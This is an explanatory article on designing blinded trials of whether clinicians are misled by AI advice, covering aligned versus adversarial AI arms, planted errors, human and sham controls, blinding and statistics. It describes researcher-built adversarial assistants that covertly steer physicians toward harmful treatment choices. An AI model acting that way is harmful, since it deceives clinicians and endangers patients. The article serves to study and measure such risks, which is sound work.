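# Blinded trials of whether clinicians are misled by AI: helpful AI, adversarial AI and human controls

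## What these trials compare and why they are run

In blinded trials of advice from artificial intelligence (AI), doctors or other clinicians make decisions about patients without knowing whether researchers have set up the AI to help them or to go wrong. Researchers run these trials to find out whether clinicians notice bad advice and whether it makes their decisions worse. Nearly all the trials use case descriptions instead of patients under treatment, because deliberately giving wrong advice about a real patient could hurt someone.

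The AI in these trials is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists alerts, reminders, ready-made sets of orders for a given condition and help with diagnosis among the examples. The FDA exempts such software from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Only an experiment can show whether clinicians actually do this review.

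Recent trials mostly concern large language models, AI programs such as the one behind ChatGPT that produce human-like text in reply to a typed question. Two-thirds of American physicians use them in clinical practice, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. Older alert systems display a warning about a drug, while a language model can produce paragraphs of argument for its recommendation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, clinicians put less effort into thinking of an alternative and so are more likely to accept it uncritically.

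### Why testing the AI alone is not enough

An easy way to evaluate a medical AI is to give it cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor working alone would have solved the other ten. If she accepts the 90 correct answers and fixes the ten wrong ones, they score 100 together. If she accepts everything, they score 90. If she distrusts the AI and overrules only correct answers, they score below 90. The AI alone scores 90 in all three situations, so testing it alone doesn't show how well the doctor will do with it.

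Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains why the problem is greater for AI than for older instruments. A laboratory analyser gives the clinician a number to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies an interpretation that directly enters the clinician's deliberation. The clinician and the system therefore need to be evaluated together. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares AI with drugs, some of which work in a test tube but fail in people.

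Counting how often clinicians accept AI advice doesn't measure whether they are misled, because a doctor who accepts ten good recommendations has the same acceptance rate as one who accepts ten bad ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier evaluations for either studying AI outputs in isolation or measuring acceptance regardless of whether the advice was good. Because text from a language model can be both convincing and wrong, *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, recommends evaluating persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* similarly criticizes studies that score the model's diagnosis but neglect how its explanation affects the physician.

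### The case, the comparison and the right answer

Most of these experiments start from a vignette, a written account of a real or invented clinical case, and ask participants to make decisions about it. Every participant sees the same patient, and the researchers can change one thing at a time. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, list some factors worth varying before a hospital installs a system: the clinical risk, the amount of information about the AI, and the AI's result.

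In an invented example, a 58-year-old man visits a general practice after his chest felt tight on the stairs that morning. The tightness lasted ten minutes and went away when he sat down, and he feels well now. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows a change that was not there last year. The right option is to give him aspirin and send him to the emergency department at once, because he may be at the start of a heart attack. The harmful option is to send him home with a daily low-dose aspirin and an appointment in a week. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar choice, using a video of an actor describing the symptoms. It counted emergency referral as correct and a return visit in a week as not urgent enough.

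Researchers need at least two versions of the advice. They randomly assign each doctor to one version so that the groups do not differ systematically. The simplest such experiment compares one outcome between two versions, and software companies call it an A/B test. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* traces its methods to the same origins as the randomised trial in medicine.

Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, used the method in a hospital's record system. In one test they randomised patients between the existing influenza vaccination alert and a new one, which told nurses that they could order the vaccine without a doctor's signature. If the hospital had simply replaced the old alert, a change in staffing or the time of year could have been mistaken for an effect of the new wording. Trials of misleading advice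 also assign versions at random, but the versions differ in whether the advice is sound, and the outcome is what the clinician decides. Blinding adds a further safeguard by keeping participants or scorers from knowing which version is which.

Researchers score the participants' decisions against a reference standard, usually an expert consensus fixed beforehand so that nobody can adjust it after seeing what the participants chose. Some cases have a clearer right answer than others. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, put one prescribing error into each of their scenarios and chose errors serious enough that the medicine was wrong under any circumstances. Experts are more likely to disagree about how to treat severe infections, so Sivaraman and colleagues had five sepsis experts rate every treatment available to the physicians in each case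 before recruitment began.

A trial that tries to lead doctors towards harm must define a harmful option as well as a correct one. In the chest-pain case, a doctor might also choose something in between, such as a stress test within three days. The share of correct decisions can therefore fall without an equal rise in the share of harmful ones.

### Automation bias

These trials test for what is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The term is older than language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

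The bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice, for example by booking an appointment in a week because the assistant wrongly recommended it. In an omission error, the clinician misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, an assistant that lists abnormal findings but gives no advice might include a patient's cholesterol and leave out the change on his ECG. A doctor who assumes the list is complete might then send him home without looking at the tracing.

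The terms can be confusing because a commission error may consist of doing nothing. Lyell and colleagues tested medical students on a simulated prescribing system that, when set to be wrong, failed to warn about the one dangerous medicine in the scenario and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine made an omission error. Those who left out the safe medicine because of the false alarm made a commission error, since they had followed the system's advice. Reports on the quality of AI systems, such as the study that PPC Land describes, also use "omission" for the AI's own failure to recommend a necessary test or treatment. Here it always means the clinician's error.

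A careful doctor can make either error. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system because the department's guideline tells her to. She believes, with good reason, that it diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. They suggest that overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. Following such a system would usually be sensible, but the trials concern the cases in which it is not.

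A wrong decision after wrong advice also doesn't prove automation bias, because some doctors would have sent the man with chest pain home without AI advice. To find out how many, researchers need a group that decides without advice.

### Five possible arms

An arm is one of the conditions a trial compares, and the control is the arm used as the baseline. Some trials assign each clinician to only one arm, while others have every clinician work in several, with different cases in each. "Human control" here means a comparison group of clinicians who get human advice or decide alone. In debates about AI policy, the phrase usually means human command over a machine.

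| Arm | What the doctor receives | The man with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | An assistant instructed to guide her to the option experts judge correct | It recommends the emergency department and points to the ECG |
| AI with planted errors | AI advice containing a mistake that the researchers inserted | It states that the ECG has not changed and that he can return in a week |
| Adversarial AI | An assistant instructed to guide her to a harmful option without saying so | Its undisclosed aim is the appointment in a week |
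| Human advice | Advice written by, or attributed to, a human clinician | A cardiologist's note recommends one of the two options |
| No advice (unaided control) | The case alone | She reads the history and the ECG and decides |

A planted error and an adversarial AI may push the doctor towards the same bad decision, but they model different dangers. The planted error represents an ordinary malfunction, with no strategy, and stays the same however the doctor reacts. The adversarial AI has a goal and can respond to her in conversation.

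### What each pair of arms can answer

In a hypothetical trial, 100 doctors in each arm see the man with chest pain. The number who send him home for a week is 30 in the arm without advice, 10 with aligned AI, 50 with the planted error and 70 with adversarial AI.

Comparing aligned AI with no advice shows whether good advice helps, and here it keeps 20 patients from spending a dangerous week at home. Comparing the planted error and adversarial AI with no advice shows whether faulty or deliberately misleading AI is worse than no AI. The planted error adds 20 harmful decisions, and adversarial AI adds 40.

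Comparing the planted-error arm with the aligned AI arm gives a bigger gap, 40, which is the easiest figure to misread. Half of it is harm that the error caused, and the other half is help that the doctors in the error arm never received. A trial with only these two arms cannot separate the halves. If 50 doctors without AI had sent the patient home, the gap would still be 40, even though doctors with the faulty AI would have done no worse than doctors without AI. The gap of 60 between adversarial and aligned AI needs the same caution, but when both arms use the same model, it shows how much difference the instruction makes.

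Comparing adversarial AI with the planted error shows how much a goal and the ability to adapt add to the effect of a plain mistake, provided the AI and the error point to the same harmful option. In the example, they add 20.

The human-advice arm tests whether the source of advice matters. If the cardiologist's note contains the same mistake as the AI text, comparing the two shows whether doctors catch a colleague's error more readily than a machine's. If the note is correct, comparing it with aligned AI shows whether sound advice helps more from one source than the other. Comparing human advice with no advice measures the effect of a second opinion when no AI is involved. The comparison between human advice and adversarial AI is the hardest to interpret, because unless the human adviser is also instructed to mislead, the arms differ in both source and intent, and the result cannot be attributed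 to either one.

These counts cover only the doctors' decisions. To learn whether the doctors noticed anything odd, researchers have to ask them. They have to ask in the aligned arm too, because some people will report something odd even about good advice.

No trial described so far has all five arms, and most published studies have two or three. Lyell and colleagues compared correct support, incorrect support and no support. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares AI assistance with no assistance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares error-free advice with erroneous advice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had each physician use the same model in an aligned and an adversarial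 condition. Experts set both the correct options and the harmful targets by consensus.

Fewer trials include human advice, and some of those measure a different outcome. In the protocol *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, critical care clinicians will see treatment recommendations from an AI and treatments that real clinicians gave, and will try to tell which is which. This test would not measure whether they make good decisions or follow bad advice.

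## Random assignment and blinding

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared diagnosis with and without ChatGPT, and each group had 13 fully qualified physicians and 12 still in training. Blinding guards against differences that arise later from what doctors learn during the trial. A doctor who finds out that researchers instructed her assistant to mislead her will check everything it writes, and the trial will then measure her response to that discovery instead of to the advice.

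### Who is blinded

Participant blinding means clinicians do not know which experimental condition they are in. Source blinding means they do not know whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Assessor blinding means the people who score the decisions do not know which condition produced them.

Researchers could run the chest-pain case with only one of these kinds of blinding. With participant blinding alone, each doctor knows she is consulting an AI but not whether it is aligned or adversarial, and the scorers know which version she had. With source blinding alone, some doctors get a note recommending what to do and others get nothing. Each doctor can tell which group she is in, but not whether a cardiologist or an AI wrote the note. The scorers know both. With assessor blinding alone, the doctors know whether they have an AI's help, and the scorers receive the answers without group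 names.

If the groups differ only in who wrote the advice, source blinding and participant blinding are equivalent. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab used source blinding in a study of people rating answers to medical questions, not of clinicians deciding cases. According to DHInsights, the answers came from physicians, an accurate AI and an AI that made errors, and the researchers did not tell participants the source of each answer. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that participants could not distinguish the physicians' answers from the AI's. This matters because removing labels does little to blind readers who can recognise AI writing by its style.

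Assessor blinding matters most when scoring takes judgement. Goh and colleagues asked physicians to write out their diagnoses and the evidence for and against each one, and two blinded scorers marked every case independently. Their agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is good for this kind of marking, but it leaves room for an unblinded scorer's opinion of AI to affect the marks. A scorer has almost nothing to decide when doctors choose from a fixed list and experts have already settled the right answer.

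### What "single-blind" means

In a drug trial, "single-blind" usually means that the patients do not know which treatment they are getting but the doctors do. Trials of clinical advice use the term differently. Goh and colleagues call their design single-blind, but only the scorers were blinded. The physicians knew which group they were in because the control group had explicit instructions not to use language models.

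*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), a trial of planted AI errors with 44 physicians, is also registered as "single-blind". A copy of another registry's record of the trial, on the website Syfrah (2025), lists only the outcomes assessor as blinded. But both groups received AI advice, and the flawed advice did not have to look different from the sound advice, so the physicians may not have known their group either. The label "single-blind" does not specify whether participants knew their assignment, so readers have to check.

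Kosuke Imai and his colleagues use "blinding" in another sense in their framework for testing whether AI helps people make decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail or release the arrested person without a deposit. The judge knew when there was a recommendation, but the arrested person did not.

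The framework describes each case with four variables, each 0 or 1. The chest-pain column shows how they would apply to a real patient.

| Symbol | What it records | 1 in the bail trial | 1 in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The AI's recommendation | Cash bail | Emergency department |
| Z | Whether the decision-maker sees it | The judge sees it | The doctor sees it |
| D | The human's decision | Cash bail | Emergency department |
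| Y | The outcome | The person misses court or commits a new crime | The patient comes to harm |

D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the recommendation, and D(0) is the decision without it. Only one happens in each case. Y(z, d) is the outcome that would follow if Z equaled z and the judge made decision d.

The framework needs three assumptions. The first is single-blindness, which means that providing the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human decision: Y(0, d) = Y(1, d) for either decision d. A judge could break this assumption by telling the arrested person what the algorithm predicted, if knowing this changed how that person behaved after release. A doctor could break it by telling the man with chest pain that the computer rated him low-risk, if that led him to ignore her advice to go to hospital.

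The second assumption, unconfoundedness, is that Z is independent of the recommendation, the potential decisions and the potential outcomes, once analysts adjust for recorded characteristics such as age. Random assignment guarantees this. The third, overlap, is that in every kind of case the judge has some chance of seeing the recommendation and some chance of not seeing it. If the judge always saw it for violent offences, the trial would have no violent cases without the recommendation for comparison.

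Together these assumptions let analysts compare the judge's errors with and without the algorithm, even though nobody learns how people required to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number N would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit. Without the algorithm, the judge releases 700 people this way and 100 of them offend. His errors are those 100 plus the N − 600 people who would have behaved well but had to pay. With the algorithm, he releases 710 and 90 offend, so his errors are 90 plus N − 620. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups, so it cancels when analysts subtract one total from the other, and the algorithm has prevented 30 errors. In the real trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often when he could see its recommendation, but his decisions did not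 become significantly more accurate.

Vignettes have no such gap, because the reference standard gives every option a score. The single-blindness assumption still applies, with the score in place of the outcome. The same decision must get the same score whichever group it came from, and blinding the assessors ensures this. The framework does not require participants to be blinded, but a trial of misleading advice does, because it studies doctors who don't know that the advice is bad.

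### What researchers can hide

Researchers cannot hide from a doctor that she is consulting an AI, but they can hide how accurate it is, what instructions it has and which of its answers contain errors. If doctors become lazier or more careful because an AI is present, the change affects the aligned and adversarial groups alike and cancels out when researchers compare them, but not when they compare either group with doctors who decide alone. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, an experiment with 225 physicians, Barrit and colleagues used the same model for the aligned and adversarial conditions, so physicians could not identify the adversarial condition from the choice of model.

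Researchers sometimes have to blind software too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered multiple-choice questions with help from CORA, an assistant that gave an answer and cited documents in support. The researchers withheld CORA's answer from the language model that highlighted relevant sentences in those documents, because it might otherwise have picked sentences that made the answer look right.

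To keep errors or instructions hidden, researchers usually need a cover story, a description of the study that leaves out the manipulation. They might invite doctors to a study of how physicians use AI assistants in cardiology, which is true but incomplete. Promising that the assistant is accurate would be worse, because it would give doctors an extra reason to believe the advice, and researchers could not tell afterwards whether the AI or the promise had misled them.

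Public registration can undermine a cover story. The AEA RCT Registry published the plan for the 44-physician trial on April 30, 2025, with an abstract stating that some recommendations would contain deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives June 20 as the trial's start date, so participants could have found the abstract in the seven weeks before the trial began. Registration is still worthwhile because it stops researchers from quietly changing their main outcome after seeing the results, but the public part of an entry can describe the comparison in general terms.

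After each participant's last case, researchers should debrief them by explaining what was concealed and why. Researchers also have to correct any planted errors, because a doctor who believed one might otherwise apply it to a real patient. If a trial recruits from only a few hospitals, doctors who have been debriefed may talk to colleagues who have not yet taken part, but postponing every debriefing until the trial ends leaves the earliest participants with false information for weeks.

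Before the debriefing, researchers can check the blinding by asking the doctors in every group which version they think they had. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors with adversarial AI guess that it was trying to mislead them. If 60 of 100 doctors with aligned AI guess the same, the doctors are just wary of experiments, and their guesses don't depend on which AI they had. If only 10 of the aligned group guess it, many doctors in the adversarial group could tell, though the check does not show how.

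### One condition or both

In a parallel-group trial, each clinician stays in one condition throughout. In a crossover trial, each clinician works in one condition and then the other, in random order. An interleaved trial mixes the conditions case by case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine, in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They counted 124 parallel and 65 crossover trials that randomised individual decision-makers, and 46 interleaved trials. The counts are approximate. An AI tool did the first extraction, and Wang changed the recorded design of 95 trials when she checked it.

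Crossover and interleaved trials compare each doctor with herself, so differences in how cautious doctors are don't distort the results. But a doctor who sees the same vignette twice will remember her first answer, so researchers have to rotate the cases between conditions. Half the doctors might use aligned AI for a chest pain case and adversarial AI for a severe headache case, while the other half do the reverse. Without this rotation, an easy headache case would make the adversarial AI look less harmful than it is.

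The order of cases can also affect the results, because doctors may get tired by the sixth vignette or get better at using the software. Showing the cases in random order, as the 44-physician trial planned to do, keeps the hardest case from always coming last. The order of steps within a case matters too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The physicians in the CORA study had to answer alone first, so they may have been harder to sway than doctors who see the advice straight away.

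Random order does not remove carry-over, in which one condition changes how a clinician behaves in the next. In a hypothetical crossover trial, doctors who start with aligned AI decide correctly 90% of the time with it. Those who start with adversarial AI decide correctly 40% of the time with it, then only 80% of the time with aligned AI, because some have become wary and reject good advice. Doctors who use the adversarial AI second also score 40%. Averaged over both orders, the scores are 85% and 40%, a difference of 45 points. Comparing only the first halves gives a difference of 50 points, free of carry-over. Analysts can always make this check, but it discards half the data and turns the study into a parallel trial.

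### How behaviour changes with repeated exposure

Carry-over also occurs between cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, criticize the usual assumption that giving advice on one case does not affect decisions about the others. They model each decision-maker's responsiveness, which is the probability that she follows the algorithm when she would otherwise have decided differently. In one model, responsiveness rises with the share of earlier cases that came with advice, because people like to work consistently. In another, it falls as the algorithm flags more cases than she has the capacity to act on. In a third, it falls as she sees the algorithm make more errors.

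A simple version of the first model shows how misleading a trial can be. Suppose a doctor follows the AI's advice whenever it has advised her on more than 60% of her cases so far, and otherwise ignores it. A trial that provides advice on every second case will find that the AI has no effect. But in a hospital that provided advice on every case from the start, she would follow it on every case after the first.

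These models describe how people might behave, and Raji and Liu explored them in simulations using data from the bail trial. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues tested for such spillover between the bail cases and found none, though the test may have been too weak to detect it. The third model also depends on feedback. Judges may learn that someone they released has committed a crime, but the physicians in the CORA study never learned whether its answers were right, so they could become distrustful only by spotting errors themselves.

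Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial could estimate at any point in a series of cases. The invented figures below are for the tenth case.

| Cases 1 to 9 | Case 10 | Correct decisions on case 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 70% |
| No AI | AI | 80% |
| AI | AI | 76% |
| AI | No AI | 67% |

The global effect compares doctors who always have AI with doctors who never do (76 − 70 = +6 points). The immediate effect is the difference AI makes to a doctor using it for the first time (80 − 70 = +10). The habituation effect is the difference previous use makes to a doctor who has AI now (76 − 80 = −4). The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect. The skilling effect is the difference previous use makes to a doctor who no longer has AI (67 − 70 = −3), and a negative value suggests that doctors have lost some of their own skill.

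Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" design to estimate all four. It randomises clinicians to have AI always, never, from some point onwards or until some point. At the tenth case, the 80% comes from doctors who are just starting to use AI, and the 67% from doctors who have just stopped. A parallel trial can estimate only the global effect, but it needs fewer doctors. If behaviour changes with exposure, an interleaved trial generally gets even the global effect wrong, because its doctors have AI for only some of their cases and form only part of the habit.

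Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for this bias when doctors become steadily more deferential. In a long trial it approaches −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, where p is the share of cases with AI, μ is the share of recommendations that are correct and β is how much full habituation raises the chance of agreeing with the AI. If p = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the bias for an AI that is right 90% of the time is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points. For an AI that is always wrong, μ is 0 and the bias is +0.1, so the trial understates the harm to doctors' decisions by 10 points compared with using the AI on every case.

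The double wedge removes the bias but needs many clinicians. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing deference, it had a smaller overall error than the interleaved design only with more than about 175 decision-makers when habituation was strong (β = 0.2), and more than about 3,678 when it was weak (β = 0.05). The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers, and only 51 of the 274 trials examined how effects change with exposure. The formulas also assume that the algorithm gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models meet neither condition, and an adversarial AI that adapts to the doctor fits these assumptions even less well.

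### How many independent decisions a trial has

The 44 physicians in the trial of planted errors had six cases each, for a total of 264 decisions. These decisions are not independent, because a good diagnostician tends to do well on all six cases and a poor one badly. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between physicians. It is 0 when a physician's score on one case doesn't help predict her score on the next, beyond what the cases and conditions already predict, and 1 when all six of her scores are the same.

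The design effect is the factor by which correlation between the same physician's decisions inflates the variance of an estimate. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per physician and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With six cases and an assumed correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 264 decisions then carry as much information as 264 / 2.5, or about 106, independent ones. Ignoring the correlation would make confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 2.5.

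A correlation of 0.3 is a cautious assumption. Goh and colleagues planned their trial with values from 0.05 to 0.15, which for six cases per physician would give a design effect between 1.25 and 1.75. The 264 decisions would then be equivalent to between 151 and 211 independent ones. Goh and colleagues' analysis allowed for differences between physicians and, separately, for differences in case difficulty. The CORA study, in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions, accounted for the correlation by resampling physicians, each with all their decisions, to calculate its confidence intervals.

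In the registration of the 44-physician trial, the entry for clustering is "No clustering", with the explanation that individual doctors will be randomised. This is correct for the randomisation, since nobody assigned whole hospitals to a condition. But the registered plan also includes a case-by-case comparison of scores, in which each doctor's six scores form a cluster.

The formula applies to a parallel trial, where each doctor is in one condition. If one group happens to have more of the good diagnosticians, its average rises for a reason unrelated to the advice, and adding cases from the same doctors does not correct the imbalance. When each doctor works in both conditions, her general ability affects her scores in both and cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. If the 44 doctors each made three decisions with sound advice and three with flawed advice, the correlation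 of 0.3 would lower the design effect to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the 264 decisions would be worth about 377 independent ones.

Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points for their scores. With that figure and a correlation of 0.3, the parallel version of the 44-physician trial could estimate the effect of flawed advice to within about 6 points, and the within-doctor version to within about 3. The within-doctor version gains less precision if some doctors are much easier to mislead than others, because that difference does not cancel when each doctor's scores are subtracted. Carry-over can remove the advantage altogether, because it biases the estimate however precise it is.

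### When a clinician grows suspicious

If a doctor works out which condition she is in during a trial, whether she still counts as blinded depends on how she found out. Suppose she is working through six cases with an adversarial AI. After the third, she decides that its advice has been consistently odd and that someone may have set it up that way. She now believes, correctly, that she is in the adversarial condition, though nobody has told her.

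The blinding failed if a doctor suspects her AI because a colleague tipped her off or she found the trial's registration online. No doctor using a compromised AI at work would have that information. If the advice itself made her suspicious, the blinding worked, and her suspicion is one of the results the trial was designed to measure, since a doctor at work could have noticed the same thing in the same way. In an intermediate case, she becomes suspicious because she knows that she is in an experiment and that experiments often involve tricks. That kind of suspicion would also affect doctors with aligned AI.

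Researchers should not drop doctors from the analysis for becoming suspicious of the AI. If 70 of 100 doctors with adversarial AI wrongly send a man with chest pain home, and 20 of the other 30 became suspicious, leaving out those 20 would raise the share of harmful decisions from 70% to 87.5%, because it removes doctors who protected their patient. The main analysis should keep all doctors in their assigned groups, an approach called intention to treat. A second analysis can report what suspicious doctors did, provided it does not treat them as a random sample of the group.

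Suspicion of the adversarial AI causes more trouble in a crossover trial. A physician who uses the aligned AI next may reject good advice, and her decisions no longer show how she would have behaved with a trustworthy assistant. Barrit and colleagues had each physician work in both conditions, so this could have happened in their experiment. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation, but 49 of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI reported something unusual about it. Even a vague sense that an assistant is unreliable can carry over to the next condition. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing decisions made with the aligned AI between physicians who used it first and those who used it second. Asking about suspicion after every case would show when it began, but the question itself would make physicians more wary.

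## The control condition: no advice, human advice or sham AI

A trial needs an unaided arm because the gap between the two AI arms combines the harm from adversarial AI with the loss of aligned AI's help, as in the chest-pain example. Suppose doctors decide correctly 80% of the time with aligned AI, 60% alone and 45% with adversarial AI. Of the 35-point gap between the AI arms, 20 points are lost help and 15 are harm.

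As a formula, the split is:

aligned − adversarial = (aligned − unaided) + (unaided − adversarial)

35 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 45)

The unaided figure appears in both brackets with opposite signs, so an error in it makes one part too big and the other too small. With 100 doctors in each arm making one decision each, chance could easily produce an unaided figure of 65% instead of 60%. The estimated help would then fall to 15 points and the harm would rise to 20, while the gap stayed the same. In a trial of that size, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 22 to 48 points for the gap, from 8 to 32 for the help and from 1 to 29 for the harm. A trial can be large enough to show that a gap exists but too small to estimate precisely how much of it is harm.

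The difficulty of the cases limits how much benefit or harm a trial can measure. If doctors solve 95% of the cases alone, aligned AI can raise their score by at most 5 percentage points. If they solve 20% alone, adversarial AI can lower it by at most 20 points. The same adversarial AI could therefore look much more harmful in a trial with easy cases than in one with hard cases.

The control group can be doctors without AI, doctors given a human's advice, or doctors given sham AI, which is output presented as AI advice that carries no real information about the case. The table extends the invented trial to all of these controls.

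| Control | Correct decisions | Gap to aligned AI (80%) | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60% | 20 points | Whether the AI helps |
| Sham AI | 63% | 17 points | What the content of the advice adds, apart from the effect of seeing "AI advice" at all |
| The same advice, attributed to a human | 78% | 2 points | Whether it matters that the source is an AI |

### Clinicians deciding without AI

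Clinicians in an unaided arm usually have some help other than AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the language model GPT-4 set up to work on diagnoses with a doctor. The doctor and the AI each analyse the case, and the AI then summarises where they agree and disagree and comments on each proposed diagnosis. The trial included 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and then revised or kept their answers after reading the AI's analysis.

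Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The average score was 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. Both improvements over conventional resources were statistically significant, but the difference between the two AI groups was not.

The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. The rise from 75% to 82% compares those answers with the ones the same physicians gave on the same case a few minutes later, after seeing the AI's analysis. Some of that improvement may have come from physicians catching their own mistakes on a second look. A group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much. The rise from 75% to 85% compares different physicians. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five people,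 and more than half of the AI-first group came from one Boston hospital, compared with about a third of the AI-second group.

The first answers might also be too low a baseline, because a physician who knows an AI analysis is coming may put in less effort. The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring, and its randomised control group, which never had a language model, reached a median score of 74%. The first answers in the later trial scored almost the same, at 75%, so the physicians do not seem to have put in less effort.

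The older trial is less useful for explaining why the new system worked. Physicians in that 2024 trial, by Goh and colleagues, did not do significantly better with ordinary GPT-4 than with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the collaborative design. But 32% of the physicians in the older trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the newer one, and practice with such tools might also explain the difference. Researchers would have to randomise physicians between the ordinary and collaborative versions to separate the two explanations.

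Asking doctors for a first answer, instead of using a separate unaided group, lets researchers see individual decisions change. For the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient, scores rose in 52 of the AI-second group's cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. A separate control group would have shown only the net improvement. In the invented trial, the same method could show, for example, whether the 15 points of harm came from 15 doctors in 100 going from right to wrong, or from 25 doing so while another 10 became wary, looked at the case more closely and went from wrong to right. But, as in the CORA study, doctors who answer alone first may be harder to sway, so the method may understate the harm.

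Everett and colleagues also scored 30 analyses produced by the AI alone. These averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%, and the physicians who worked with the AI did no better. This comparison tests whether doctors add anything to the AI's performance. They may add nothing even when a comparison with unaided doctors shows that the AI helps considerably.

### Sham AI

Patients in the control group of a drug trial often take a placebo, because the expectation of being treated can itself change how people feel. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Rigorous and Cost-effective Clinical Trials for Artificial Intelligence Models*, argue that trials of medical AI need something similar for the clinicians. They propose two controls. In the no-model control, clinicians diagnose alone. In the "invisible random model" control, they see predictions unrelated to the patient, while the researchers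 hide information about the model, including how good it is. Gao and colleagues cite a survey that found 39 randomised trials of AI tools, of which 36 used standard care as the control and only two used a sham.

One study used two controls, no model and random predictions, with 125 clinicians from 14 medical centres. The clinicians diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of past patients. Their accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC). For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is the average of the share of patients with sepsis whom clinicians identify and the share of patients without it whom they correctly rule out. Guessing gives 50%. The clinicians reached 64.45% alone and 67.82% with random predictions, an improvement of 3.37 percentage points. With real models, the improvement ranged from 1.95 to 10.9 points, depending on the model and on whether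 clinicians knew its quality. The model with the 1.95-point improvement helped less than random predictions did, but it would look slightly helpful in a trial with only a no-model control.

Following random predictions cannot have caused the improvement. If a doctor who is right 65% of the time adopts a random yes-or-no prediction in every fifth case, she will be right half the time in those cases, and her overall accuracy will fall to 62%. Gao and colleagues suggest that clinicians become more cautious when they work with a model, especially when it disagrees with them. A doctor who rechecks the chart because the model disagreed with her may find something she missed, even if the prediction was random.

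The 3.37-point difference could also be due to chance. This part of the study had 6,000 diagnoses in eight conditions, or about 750 in each. If the diagnoses are independent and half of the patients have sepsis, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 5 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that random predictions help. A sham control is still needed to tell whether a small benefit comes from the model's information or from the extra caution.

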